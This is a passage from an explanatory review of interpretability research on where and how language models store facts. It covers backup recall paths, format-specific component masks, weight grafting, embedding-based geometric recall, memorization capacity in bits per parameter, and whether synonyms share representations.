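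To look for redundancy, Hochman and colleagues continued the search past the end of the main path, up to the last layer. For about four in five prompts, they found a different path. The two paths can share layers, but the alternative ones were longer and used mostly deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. The alternative paths were not just a by-product of feeding in hidden states about the wrong person, because path lengths hardly changed when the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead. In that test, the alternative paths ended even deeper.

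Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use these backup paths in normal runs, and that they could be remnants of training. This limitation is serious because a deep layer normally receives a hidden state that the early layers have already enriched, whereas on an alternative path it may receive something close to the raw embedding. The experiment shows that deep layers can process the name when researchers route it through them, but not that they do so in normal runs. The search may also have missed some paths, since it looked for only two kinds and did not try every combination.

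In a 2022 study of a different task, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that took over only when the researchers disabled the heads that normally did the same job. Such backups make removal experiments hard to interpret, because removing a component can leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally relies on it.

The paths may also explain why editing succeeds in so many layers. If the name has to pass through several steps, an edit at any of them can change the answer, wherever the original information came from.

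### One fact in six question formats

A database has one entry for the capital of France and uses it for every query that needs it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work the same way. If they do, a model that has learned a fact in one question format should be able to use it in every other format it has mastered.

Researchers tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 snapshots of its training on 230 facts, such as capitals, official languages and the instruments that musicians play. They used six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right answer from four, choosing the wrong answer from two, and judging a statement true or false. The model counted as knowing a fact in a format when the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over ten wordings, exceeded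 0.6. It counted as having mastered a format when it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

Let *E*(*f*, *t*) be the snapshot at which the model first knows fact *f* in format *t*. If there is a single store, then

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max( *E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t*) ),

where *E*(*t*) is the snapshot at which the model masters the format. For example, if the model can answer the open question about France at snapshot 20 and masters multiple choice at snapshot 30, it should pick "Paris" from a list by snapshot 30.

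This prediction was violated in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. In a model with 32 billion weights, the violation rate was 50.3 percent. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference in the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's violation rate fell to 33.5 percent.

But a quarter of the facts is a low threshold for mastery. A model that has only just reached it may still be bad at multiple choice, and would then miss some facts even if it had a single store. Formats also differ in how much knowledge they require, since recognising "Paris" in a list is easier than producing it. Facts that the model first knew in a choice format appeared on time in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, excluding the true-or-false format, which it mastered very late. A single store could explain this if it held those facts only weakly.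 That explanation is less convincing for facts that the model could already produce, which appeared on time in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the formats.

Elhelo and colleagues also measured what determined the log-probability of the right answer. In the finished model, the fact accounted for 35 percent of the variance, the format for 3 percent, and the combination of the two for 23 percent. The rest came from differences in wording. If the model stored each fact once and had a general skill for each format, the combination should have had no effect. But the fact alone accounted for more than the combination did, which suggests that the formats also have a good deal in common.

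### Masks for necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the components behind each format in four finished models, with 7 to 27 billion weights. For one fact in one format, such as the open question about France's capital, they trained a mask, which is a set of on-off switches for all the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. Training minimises a sum of four losses:

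*L* = *L*(necessity) + *L*(sufficiency) + *L*(specificity) + β *L*(sparsity)

The necessity loss is small if switching off the selected components lowers the probability of "Paris" to the level of chance. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced "France" in the question with meaningless characters such as "xx", then copied in the selected components' activations from the original question. The sufficiency loss is small if "Paris" becomes as likely as it was with the original question. The specificity loss penalises both interventions if they affect other capitals in the same format, or France's capital in other formats. The last term, weighted by β, keeps the selection small. The researchers trained the masks for a fact one after another, and each mask could use only components that earlier masks had not selected, so masks for different formats never overlapped.

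They tested the masks on wordings not used in training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a mask's components lowered accuracy in the target format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. It changed accuracy on other facts in that format, and on the same fact in other formats, by at most 8 percent. Copying in the components' activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, accuracy fell by 10 to 93 percent in the target format and changed by at most 2 percent elsewhere.

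These results are good evidence that models have small sets of components specific to one fact in one format. Elhelo and colleagues also conclude that models use such sets instead of a shared store, but this does not follow from the results. Suppose a model has three groups of neurons. Group A, in an early layer, adds the information that the capital is Paris to the hidden state at "France". Group B, in a later layer, uses this information to answer an open question, and group C uses it to answer a multiple-choice question.

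| Group switched off | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Right |
| C | Right | Wrong |

Group A is a shared store, but the specificity loss penalises any mask that includes it. Training would therefore select B for open questions and C for multiple choice, and the two masks would not overlap. The sufficiency test would not reveal A either, because the activations copied from B come from a run with A intact and already contain its contribution.

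Elhelo and colleagues consider a version of this objection. They point out that if B were general machinery for answering open questions, switching it off would also affect answers about other capitals, but it did not. B must therefore be specific to France as well as to open questions, and they argue that such a component already encodes the fact. Their argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the model has B and C, and the model could still have A as well.

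Elhelo and colleagues checked whether their rule against overlap had produced the separation. Masks trained without the rule worked about as well and still shared few neurons. For two formats of the same fact, an average of 5% of the neurons in either mask were in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. They take this to suggest "a very small shared core but largely disjoint encodings". But the overlap is about twelve times what chance would produce, and the specificity loss was still on, so training was pushing shared neurons out of the masks. The 5% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how much the formats share.

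Some of their other results also point to sharing. The masks for true-or-false questions and for choosing the wrong answer were the hardest to separate from the rest. When accuracy in the target format fell only slightly, the remaining accuracy may have depended on components that the mask had to avoid because other formats used them too. A more direct test would be to search for components whose removal makes the model lose one fact in every format, without penalizing the mask for including shared components.

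The masks also provide better evidence that one format's components can back up another's. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the components for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Switching off the components for whichever other format did the most damage lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers and by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning. While writing out its reasoning, the model apparently uses components that it otherwise needs for other formats. It does this while generating its own text, so the redundancy does not depend on researchers inserting hidden states from another prompt.

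### Two routes for newly learned facts

Nobody knows how the facts in these experiments got into the weights. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, taught models new facts so that they could compare the weights before and after. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 3 billion weights each, on roughly 10,000 short texts about invented films with real actors. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and used the new weights at some token positions and the old weights at the others.

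Unlike activation patching, grafting leaves the hidden state in place and changes only what the model computes from it. It can therefore show whether a component adds new information or just passes on what it received.

The new weights could supply the co-star in two ways, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, with new weights only at the first actor's name, the model added the co-star to the hidden state there, and the old weights at the end of the prompt could extract it. In recall, with new weights only at the last position, the model could still produce the co-star in response to the name, even though the hidden state at the name contained nothing about the new film.

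Either route alone gave good results for some models and prompts, and together they nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Accuracy was close to zero with new weights everywhere except at these two positions. Recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment.

Nief and colleagues used a known weakness of language models to find where recall happens. A model trained only on sentences in which Tom Cruise comes before Josh Hartnett does not learn to name Cruise when Hartnett comes first. The researchers trained one model on a single order and another on both, so that both had learned the kind of sentence but only one had learned the fact in the order tested. In Gemma and Llama, most of the difference between the two models came from the MLPs and the attention output matrix in the last quarter of the layers,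 far from the early and middle MLPs that tracing had identified.

In this experiment, one round of training stored the same fact in two places, probably because training adjusts every weight that can reduce the error. If changes at the name and at the last position both help, training makes both, and no step checks whether the fact is already stored elsewhere.

The evidence is less clear on how often one route is enough. An answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens. Single routes did worse under stricter criteria and after gentler fine-tuning. They also did worse when Nief and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films instead of texts written from templates, although the two routes together again came close to full performance. Facts learned over months of ordinary training may be stored differently.

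### Copies that training does not merge

*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows that training often fails to merge duplicate copies of a fact, even though storing the fact twice uses up capacity. Howe and Wingate wrote ordinary English text in up to eight separate vocabularies, so that "tiger" was a different token in each. The statistics of the text were otherwise the same, and a model could in principle use the same layers for all the vocabularies.

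Models with up to about a billion weights mostly failed to do this. With more vocabularies, the models learned more slowly and ended with higher error. With eight vocabularies, a model with 42 million weights needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error. Both problems disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave "tiger" the same initial embedding in every vocabulary, so a shared solution existed, but training did not find it from a random start. This fits the earlier example of the lion and the tiger, since random embeddings hardly overlap and so provide little basis for sharing to begin.

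Showing the models the same passage in two vocabularies was often not enough either. They quickly learned to translate between the vocabularies, but in most conditions they still processed the two separately.

Howe and Wingate also trained small models on biographies and on questions and answers about the same people, which is closer to the question formats in Elhelo and colleagues' study. These models did worse than models with a separate vocabulary for each kind of text, which suggests that the two formats were competing for the same weights. In ordinary text, though, "Paris" is the same token in a question and a statement, which should make sharing easier than with separate vocabularies. The experiments show how duplicate copies of facts can arise and last, but not how common they are in large models.

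### How small sets and redundancy can both be real

Researchers continue to find small sets of weights that a model needs for particular facts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) breaks the weights of GPT-2 small into simple pieces. Suppressing two pieces of the first MLP layer that respond to "obe" and "Bryant" made the model much less likely to link Kobe Bryant to basketball. Suppressing one piece that responds to "Woods" did the same for Tiger Woods and golf. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), setting about one in 5,000 of Pythia-1B's weights to zero almost eliminated the model's ability to recite memorised passages but only modestly affected how well it predicted other text.

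A model can store a fact more than once and still fail when it loses a few neurons. Removing weights shows what the model relies on in that run, while searching for alternative paths shows what it could do if information took another route. Suppose a model's early layers add 5 to the score of "German", and its deep layers could also add 5, but only if they received the name in a form they never get in a normal run. Removing a few neurons from the early layers would then make the model fail, even though its deep layers could produce the answer.

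A small set of neurons may also be enough for only one way of asking about a fact. If the model uses one group of 100 neurons to complete "The tiger's coat has" and a different group to judge whether tigers have stripes, each group is small and specific, but neither is the location of the fact. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found something like this with knowledge neurons in Llama 3 8B. For 77 percent of facts, all three methods tested identified largely different neurons for different wordings. Erasing the neurons for one wording of such a fact had a success score of 0.34 out of 1 on that wording, but only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The full set of neurons that help with such a fact is evidently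 neither small nor specific to it.

Finally, if recall takes several steps, breaking any one of them can lose the answer. The pieces of GPT-2 small that respond to "obe" and "Bryant" may store the link to basketball, or they may help the model recognise Kobe Bryant. In the second case, suppressing them would make the model lose the sport no matter which layer supplies it. One could tell the two apart by suppressing the same pieces and asking the model where Bryant was born. If it had lost that too, the pieces would be part of its representation of Bryant rather than of any single fact about him.

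## Facts as part of the vector for each person, place or thing

A model could also store facts about tigers in the vector for "tiger". That vector would contain the tiger's family, habitat and coat, and later weights would only pick out the one relevant to the text. Those weights would work the same way for every animal and hold no facts about any of them. Lions and tigers would have similar vectors because many of the facts about them are the same. If MLPs are key-value memories, by contrast, the subject's vector is only a key, and the fact is in the weights that respond to it.

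### Random vectors as keys

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, work out how much a model can store if its vectors for subjects contain no facts at all. They give each subject a random vector **e** and each answer a random vector **u**, all of length 1. A matrix then stores the facts as a sum with one term per fact:

*W* = **u**(stripes) **e**(tiger)ᵀ + **u**(mane) **e**(lion)ᵀ + …

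Multiplying this matrix by the tiger's vector gives

*W* **e**(tiger) = **u**(stripes) + (**e**(lion) · **e**(tiger)) **u**(mane) + …

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference, which stays small because the random vectors are nearly at right angles. A *d*-by-*d* matrix could store only *d* facts if the vectors had to be exactly at right angles. Random vectors let it store close to *d*², ignoring logarithmic factors, because interference is harmless as long as the right answer still gets the highest score.

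Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can recall a whole set of random facts if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In the small models they trained, more attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP.

Researchers call this design an associative memory. All the facts share one matrix, but the tiger's vector contains no information about tigers and is no closer to the lion's vector than to the truck's. The vectors in real language models are clearly different. Nichani and colleagues keep the vectors fixed because a larger network uses them for many purposes and cannot adjust them to suit one memory.

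### A vector made of answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, ask what changes if training can adjust the vectors too. In their construction, every possible answer has a code made of 1s and −1s. A subject's vector consists of the codes for all its answers, one block per relation, followed by a single zero. With invented codes of four numbers each, the vectors for lion and tiger could look like this:

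| | Block 1: family | Block 2: habitat | Block 3: coat | Last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | cats (1, 1, 1, 1) | savanna (1, −1, 1, −1) | plain (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| Tiger | cats (1, 1, 1, 1) | forest (1, 1, −1, −1) | striped (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 |

The vector for a relation is all zeros except for its last entry, which is the number of the block that holds the answer. Given "tiger" and "coat", attention adds the two vectors. The sum keeps the tiger's blocks unchanged and ends in 3, the number of the block that holds the tiger's coat.

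The MLP then gives each block a penalty *p*, equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the last entry. Here the penalties are 4 for family, 2 for habitat and 0 for coat. It replaces every entry *v* in the block with

ReLU(*v* − *p*) − ReLU(−*v* − *p*).

If *p* is 0, this equals *v*, so the coat block stays the same. If *p* is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because *v* is always between −1 and 1. The family and habitat blocks therefore become zero, and the three blocks add up to (−1, −1, 1, 1), the code for "striped". The same MLP would return "plain" for the lion. Adding the jaguar would only require writing a vector for it.

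The family block contributes 4 to the dot product of the lion's and tiger's vectors, and the other two blocks contribute 0. Each vector has a squared length of 12, so their cosine similarity is 1/3. A jaguar has the same family and habitat as the tiger but a spotted coat, so its similarity to the tiger would be about 2/3. A trout shares none of these answers, so its similarity to the tiger would be close to 0. In general, the similarity of two subjects is roughly the proportion of relations for which they have the same answer. The family block resembles the "cat" coordinate in the earlier five-coordinate example, but it is present here because the model has to be able to name the family, whether or not the block helps with anything else.

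Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this prediction about similarity. Each relation in their task pairs subjects with answers one to one, so no two animals could belong to the same family. But the construction works just as well when subjects share answers.

### How long the vectors must be

For *N* subjects and *R* relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that vectors with

*d* = 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1

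dimensions are enough. Each answer needs a code of 6 log₂ *N* numbers, and the last entry is for the relation. The proof draws the codes at random and shows that, at this length, at least one draw keeps all of them different enough to tell apart. With 4,096 subjects and three relations, log₂ *N* is 12 and the vectors need 217 numbers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 18. The width of the MLP also grows only with *R* log *N*.

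Every subject needs its own vector, so the total storage does not grow logarithmically. Doubling the number of subjects slightly more than doubles it. The 4,096 vectors contain 888,832 numbers for 12,288 facts, or about 72 per fact. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a model of this kind has about as many weights as an associative memory. The model uses less computation, however, because it stores the facts in a table and looks up one row at a time, instead of storing them in weights that process every token.

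The tiger's vector might contain the fact that its main prey is deer, but the fact that deer eat grass is in the deer's vector. To say in one pass what the tiger's main prey eats, the model needs either a wide MLP that looks up individual facts or a tiger vector that already contains the answers to all two-step questions about the tiger. With *R* relations, there are *R*^*k* questions about the tiger with *k* steps. If the model first writes "deer", it can look up the deer's vector and needs only one step at a time. In experiments with up to four steps and 16 relations, models with learned embeddings were almost always right when they wrote out the intermediate answers. When they had to answer directly, they did much worse as the number of steps and relations grew.

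### Whether training finds this solution

To test whether training produces such vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. In a control experiment, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values, so that only the other weights could store facts. With 16 relations, models with learned embeddings recalled every fact with 128 dimensions, while the controls needed 512. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 dimensions for this case, far more than necessary.

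They then varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations, and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 95 percent accuracy. This dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, and in direct proportion to the number of subjects when the embeddings were frozen and the MLP had a fixed width.

Further tests examined where the facts were stored. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from subjects' embeddings to the vectors for their answers, then applied it to subjects they had left out. With learned embeddings and enough dimensions, the map was almost always right for these new subjects. In the control it was useless, as it would be if the embeddings were arbitrary keys. The researchers also used these maps to change one answer in a subject's embedding. The model's prediction changed to match, and its answers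 for other relations mostly stayed the same.

The third test is the most convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, including its MLP, and invented a new set of facts. They calculated new subject embeddings from the linear maps, without training, and the model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that had stored the old facts could not have produced these answers. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave results close to chance.

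The errors of models with too few dimensions are also consistent with this. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, 84 percent of the wrong answers were correct for the same subject but a different relation, like answering "striped" when asked for a tiger's habitat. The figure was only 39 percent for a control with similar accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to those of language models that confuse one capital city with another. The comparison seems weak, because confusing capitals gets the relation right and the subject wrong, while most errors in the experiment got the subject right and the relation wrong. Any answer in their task could also belong to any relation, whereas in real text "striped" is never a habitat.

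### When memorising produces geometry

Ravfogel and colleagues take the term "geometric" from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a graph in which many long paths lead out from one central point. They trained transformers to memorise which points were neighbours and to give the route from the centre to some of the end points, then tested them on routes to other end points. With an associative memory, a model would have to find the first step by working back along the whole path, one lookup at a time, and nothing in the training teaches the intermediate lookups.

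The models succeeded even on very large graphs. In experiments on smaller graphs, their vectors for two points reflected how far apart the points were in the graph, including points that had never appeared together. This happened even when a lookup table would have taken up no more space. In a simpler network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to leading eigenvectors, like those that separate animals from plants in word vectors. They leave open why it happens in transformers.

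Memorising does not always have this effect. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers to name a node that follows a given one in graphs of 60 nodes. For a simple chain, the models were perfect, but the distances between their vectors were almost uncorrelated with distances in the chain (rank correlation 0.04). For a network in which most links join nearby nodes, the correlation was 0.63. Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to how interchangeable the nodes are.

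The result is consistent with a construction in which vectors consist of answers, and may even support it. In a chain, each node's only answer is the next node, and no two nodes share an answer, so their vectors would be unrelated codes, as Reddy and colleagues found. In the other network, nearby nodes share some neighbours, so their vectors would overlap.

### Pretrained language models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for answers in the subject vectors of five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They used 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with 42 relations such as birthplace and founding year. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the hidden state at the subject to the unembedding of the answer's first token, and tested it on other subjects. They repeated this with an existing set of Wikipedia facts, using only those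 the model knew. On these facts, the right answer ranked first out of the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 percent of the time in the best layer, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

Accuracy varied a lot between relations. In the Wikipedia set, it was about 85 percent for the languages a person speaks but only 30 to 40 percent for birthplace. Some of the accuracy for languages may come from the form of people's names rather than stored facts about them. The researchers did not change these hidden states to see whether the answers changed, so the evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

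A more basic difference from the one-layer models is that the vector is no longer just an embedding. For people, the average score was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 in the best layer, where ranking the right answer first scores 1, ranking it second scores 1/2, and so on. The best layers were usually in the second half of the network. Much of the information must therefore come from the layers in between. For example, early MLPs add "Marvel" and "Stark" to the hidden state for "Iron Man". The two views are compatible if early MLPs act as a memory that adds facts about the tiger's coat and habitat to its vector, and later layers select from that vector.

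### Bits per parameter

Researchers have also measured, in bits, how many facts fit into a given number of weights. Choosing one of 4,096 equally likely answers takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096. If a trained model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, it is one bit short of certainty, so it has stored 11 bits. As the set of random facts grows, the total number of bits stored eventually stops rising. Dividing that total by the number of weights gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

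In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) applied this approach to biographies of invented people, with about 48 bits of information per person in randomly chosen attributes such as birth date, university and employer. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, removing all the MLPs barely changed capacity per parameter, which is further evidence that attention weights can store facts.

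In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of random tokens instead and found that models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. They describe their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best solution.

Most estimates from 2026 are near 2. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.00 as a lower bound for a small set of weights added to a pretrained Qwen model. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only 0.78 for transformers trained on random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the task and the training.

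Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) made the newest measurement, which is also the most relevant to subject vectors. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could recall every fact in a random set, with a separate token for each subject. Like Ravfogel and colleagues, they found that the width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the model had only 4,617 attention and MLP weights, fewer than one for every ten facts, but the embedding table contained 99 percent of all the weights. When all the weights were counted, the six largest sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, so the model did not get around the usual limit.

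Where a model stores facts seems to depend on how many rows its embedding table has. Basareh and colleagues arranged 9,216 facts in different ways. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, and nearly all the weights were in the table. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, which put about three quarters of its weights in attention and the MLP. These shared weights presumably stored much of the information. Large language models are closer to the second case, since they store far more facts than they have tokens in their vocabulary.

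By any of these figures, models store too many facts for each to have its own neuron. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights in its input and output vectors. At 2 bits each, those weights can hold 256 facts of 12 bits, so a model with one neuron per fact would use less than 1 percent of its capacity. Separate records of about six weights per fact would fit, so capacity alone cannot rule them out. The evidence against them comes from experiments on how models use their weights.

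These measurements also use random facts, which have no common information for a model to share between them. When Basareh and colleagues made some facts follow from others, for instance by making every relation symmetric, narrower models could recall the same number of facts. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to improve on new text only once the training data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they then had to share information between examples. A property that follows from a shared category, as claws did in the five-coordinate example, doesn't have to be stored separately for each animal.

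## Do synonyms share one representation?

"Cougar" and "puma" name the same animal, but their vectors have to differ somewhere. Each name has its own embedding, and the model also has to represent facts about the word itself, such as that "Puma" is a famous brand of sports shoes. Near-synonyms differ even more. "Big" and "large" mean the same thing when describing a house, but a "big sister" is an older sister, so a model that treated the two words as one would make bad predictions for both.

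Synonyms can help test whether a model represents meanings or words, because they change the token while keeping the meaning nearly constant. A word with two unrelated senses, like "bank", allows the reverse test. Most published tests use large sets of words from WordNet rather than single pairs like cougar and puma.

### Why cosine similarity misleads

A high cosine similarity between "big" and "large" would be weak evidence that synonyms share a representation, because "big" and "small" are similar too. Both describe size, and both occur before "house", "dog" and "company". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) gives the example of "happy" and "sad", which share contexts such as "person", "feeling" and "day". Vectors learned from co-occurrence will place such antonyms close together despite their opposite meanings.

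A second problem is that a transformer's hidden states crowd together. After the first layers, they tend to share a large component, whatever the word is. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 3 for words about size and −3 for words about temperature, and the second is 1 for "a lot" and −1 for "a little". Then "big" and "large" are (3, 1), "small" is (3, −1) and "hot" is (−3, 1). The shared component can be represented by a third coordinate that is 10 for every word.

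| Pair | Cosine without the common component | Cosine with it |
|---|---|---|
| big, large | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| big, small | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| big, hot | −0.80 | 0.84 |

All three pairs look alike when the common component is included. A linear probe that reads only the second coordinate can still distinguish "big" from "small" without error, so a probe may detect a difference that cosine similarity misses.

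One remedy is to subtract the average vector. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this separately for every layer when they compared 5,000 nouns in eight models in *From Associations to Activations*. They also left out the embeddings, which mostly reflect a word's identity.

Averaging hidden states over the tokens of a text can make unrelated words look almost identical. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. The hidden state at one early position had such large values that it dominated the average, and fixing this required leaving out the first position.

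The rest of the sentence can also affect a word's hidden state more than the word's own meaning does. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Marcos Garcia put the synonyms "coach" and "bus", and a third word, "bicycle", into the same sentence about getting to the airport. In fewer than half of such cases, BERT's hidden state for a word like "coach" was closer to its synonym's than to the third word's. Word embeddings, which ignore the sentence, placed the synonyms closer together more often.

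### Probes for synonyms and antonyms

Diera and Scherp tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of words from WordNet, with 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the hidden states over the sentence. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to sort the pairs into the five classes, for which chance accuracy was 20 percent. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table shows the accuracy in the best layer.

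| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonym | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernym | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponym (the reverse) | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| None | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Cosine similarity, computed for words without a sentence, hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms in the layers after the embeddings, apart from a slight difference in Llama's last layer. The large values at the first position may have contributed to this. But the probes show that the models did encode the difference, and that it was easiest to read in Llama.

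The probes sometimes relied on something other than the relation itself. When Diera and Scherp swapped the two words, which turns a hyponym pair into a hypernym pair, accuracy for Llama on the original hyponym pairs fell from 0.89 to 0.65. For hypernym pairs it fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. The hyponym probe had evidently learned something that depended on word order or on which words tend to appear in such pairs.

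Next, they used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features to look for the features behind each relation. They picked the few hundred features to which the probe gave most weight, then either added them to sentences with unrelated words or set them to zero in sentences where the relation held. In Llama, adding the synonym features raised the share of unrelated pairs that the probe classed as synonyms by 66 percentage points. The equivalent increase was 79 points for antonyms, 75 for hyponyms and 69 for hypernyms. Removing the features changed the probe's correct answer in 24 percent of synonym pairs, 62 percent of antonym pairs, 41 percent of hyponym pairs and 35 percent of hypernym pairs. Removal weakened the probe's preference for the right relation most in hyponym pairs and least in hypernym pairs. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

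Diera and Scherp conclude that hyponymy depends on a compact set of features, while models encode hypernymy redundantly across many. They also conclude that the features influence antonymy reliably, while synonymy is more diffuse. These conclusions are plausible, but the causal test is weak. They chose the features because the probe relied on them, so changing them was almost bound to change the probe's answer. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but that would be expected even if the conclusions were wrong. They did not measure whether the model's own predictions changed, and they make no claim about them.

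There is also a gap between recognising synonyms and sharing a representation. With both words in one sentence, attention can compare them, and the hidden states may then carry the result of the comparison. Cao and colleagues removed this possibility by taking the two words from different sentences. Their probe scores each relation *r* as

*e*(*w*)ᵀ *W*ᵣ *e*(*v*),

where *e*(*w*) and *e*(*v*) are the last-layer hidden states of the two words and *W*ᵣ is a matrix learned for that relation. They used nouns from SemCor, a collection of older English texts in which people have marked the sense of each word, and again kept the training and test words separate.

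For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's F1 score was only 0.10 higher for synonyms than that of a probe trained on random vectors, compared with 0.25 higher for hypernyms and 0.15 for antonyms. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain word embeddings had the same 0.10 margin for synonyms, so the much larger model had no advantage. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence against the old idea that one can learn synonymy just from the contexts in which words occur.

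That conclusion seems too strong. Synonyms made up about 7 percent of the pairs, and a high F1 score is harder to get for a rare class than for one of five equal classes. The probe also had to find one matrix that works for all nouns. But the result rules out the possibility that synonyms end up at nearly the same point in the last layer while other words do not. If they did, a matrix that just measures similarity would have been enough to identify them.

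### One word in two senses, two words in one sense

A more direct approach compares the effect of sharing a word with the effect of sharing a meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) does this with 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor that each have two clearly different senses. It compares MLP neuron activations at the word in pairs of sentences under four conditions, illustrated here with "coach".

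| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "coach" (bus) and "coach" (bus) | "coach" (bus) and "coach" (trainer) |
| Different words | "coach" and "bus" | "coach" and "apple" |

In all nine models tested, from BERT to LLaMA-2-70B, the activated neurons were most similar for the same word in the same sense, followed by the same word in different senses, then synonyms, then unrelated words. The word "coach" meaning a vehicle therefore activates neurons more like those for "coach" meaning a football trainer than those for "bus".

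Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of this gap as

*R* = (same word, different sense − different words, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different words, different sense).

Suppose the similarity is 0.5 for the same word in the same sense, 0.4 for the same word in different senses, 0.2 for synonyms and 0.1 for unrelated words. Then *R* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Sharing the word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing the sense adds 0.1, so the sense accounts for a quarter of the increase. In general, its share is (1 − *R*)/2 if the two effects add up, as they nearly did in these models. If *R* were 0, the word would still matter, but only as much as the sense.

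The table gives *R* at different depths.

| Model | First layer | About a quarter | About half | About three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

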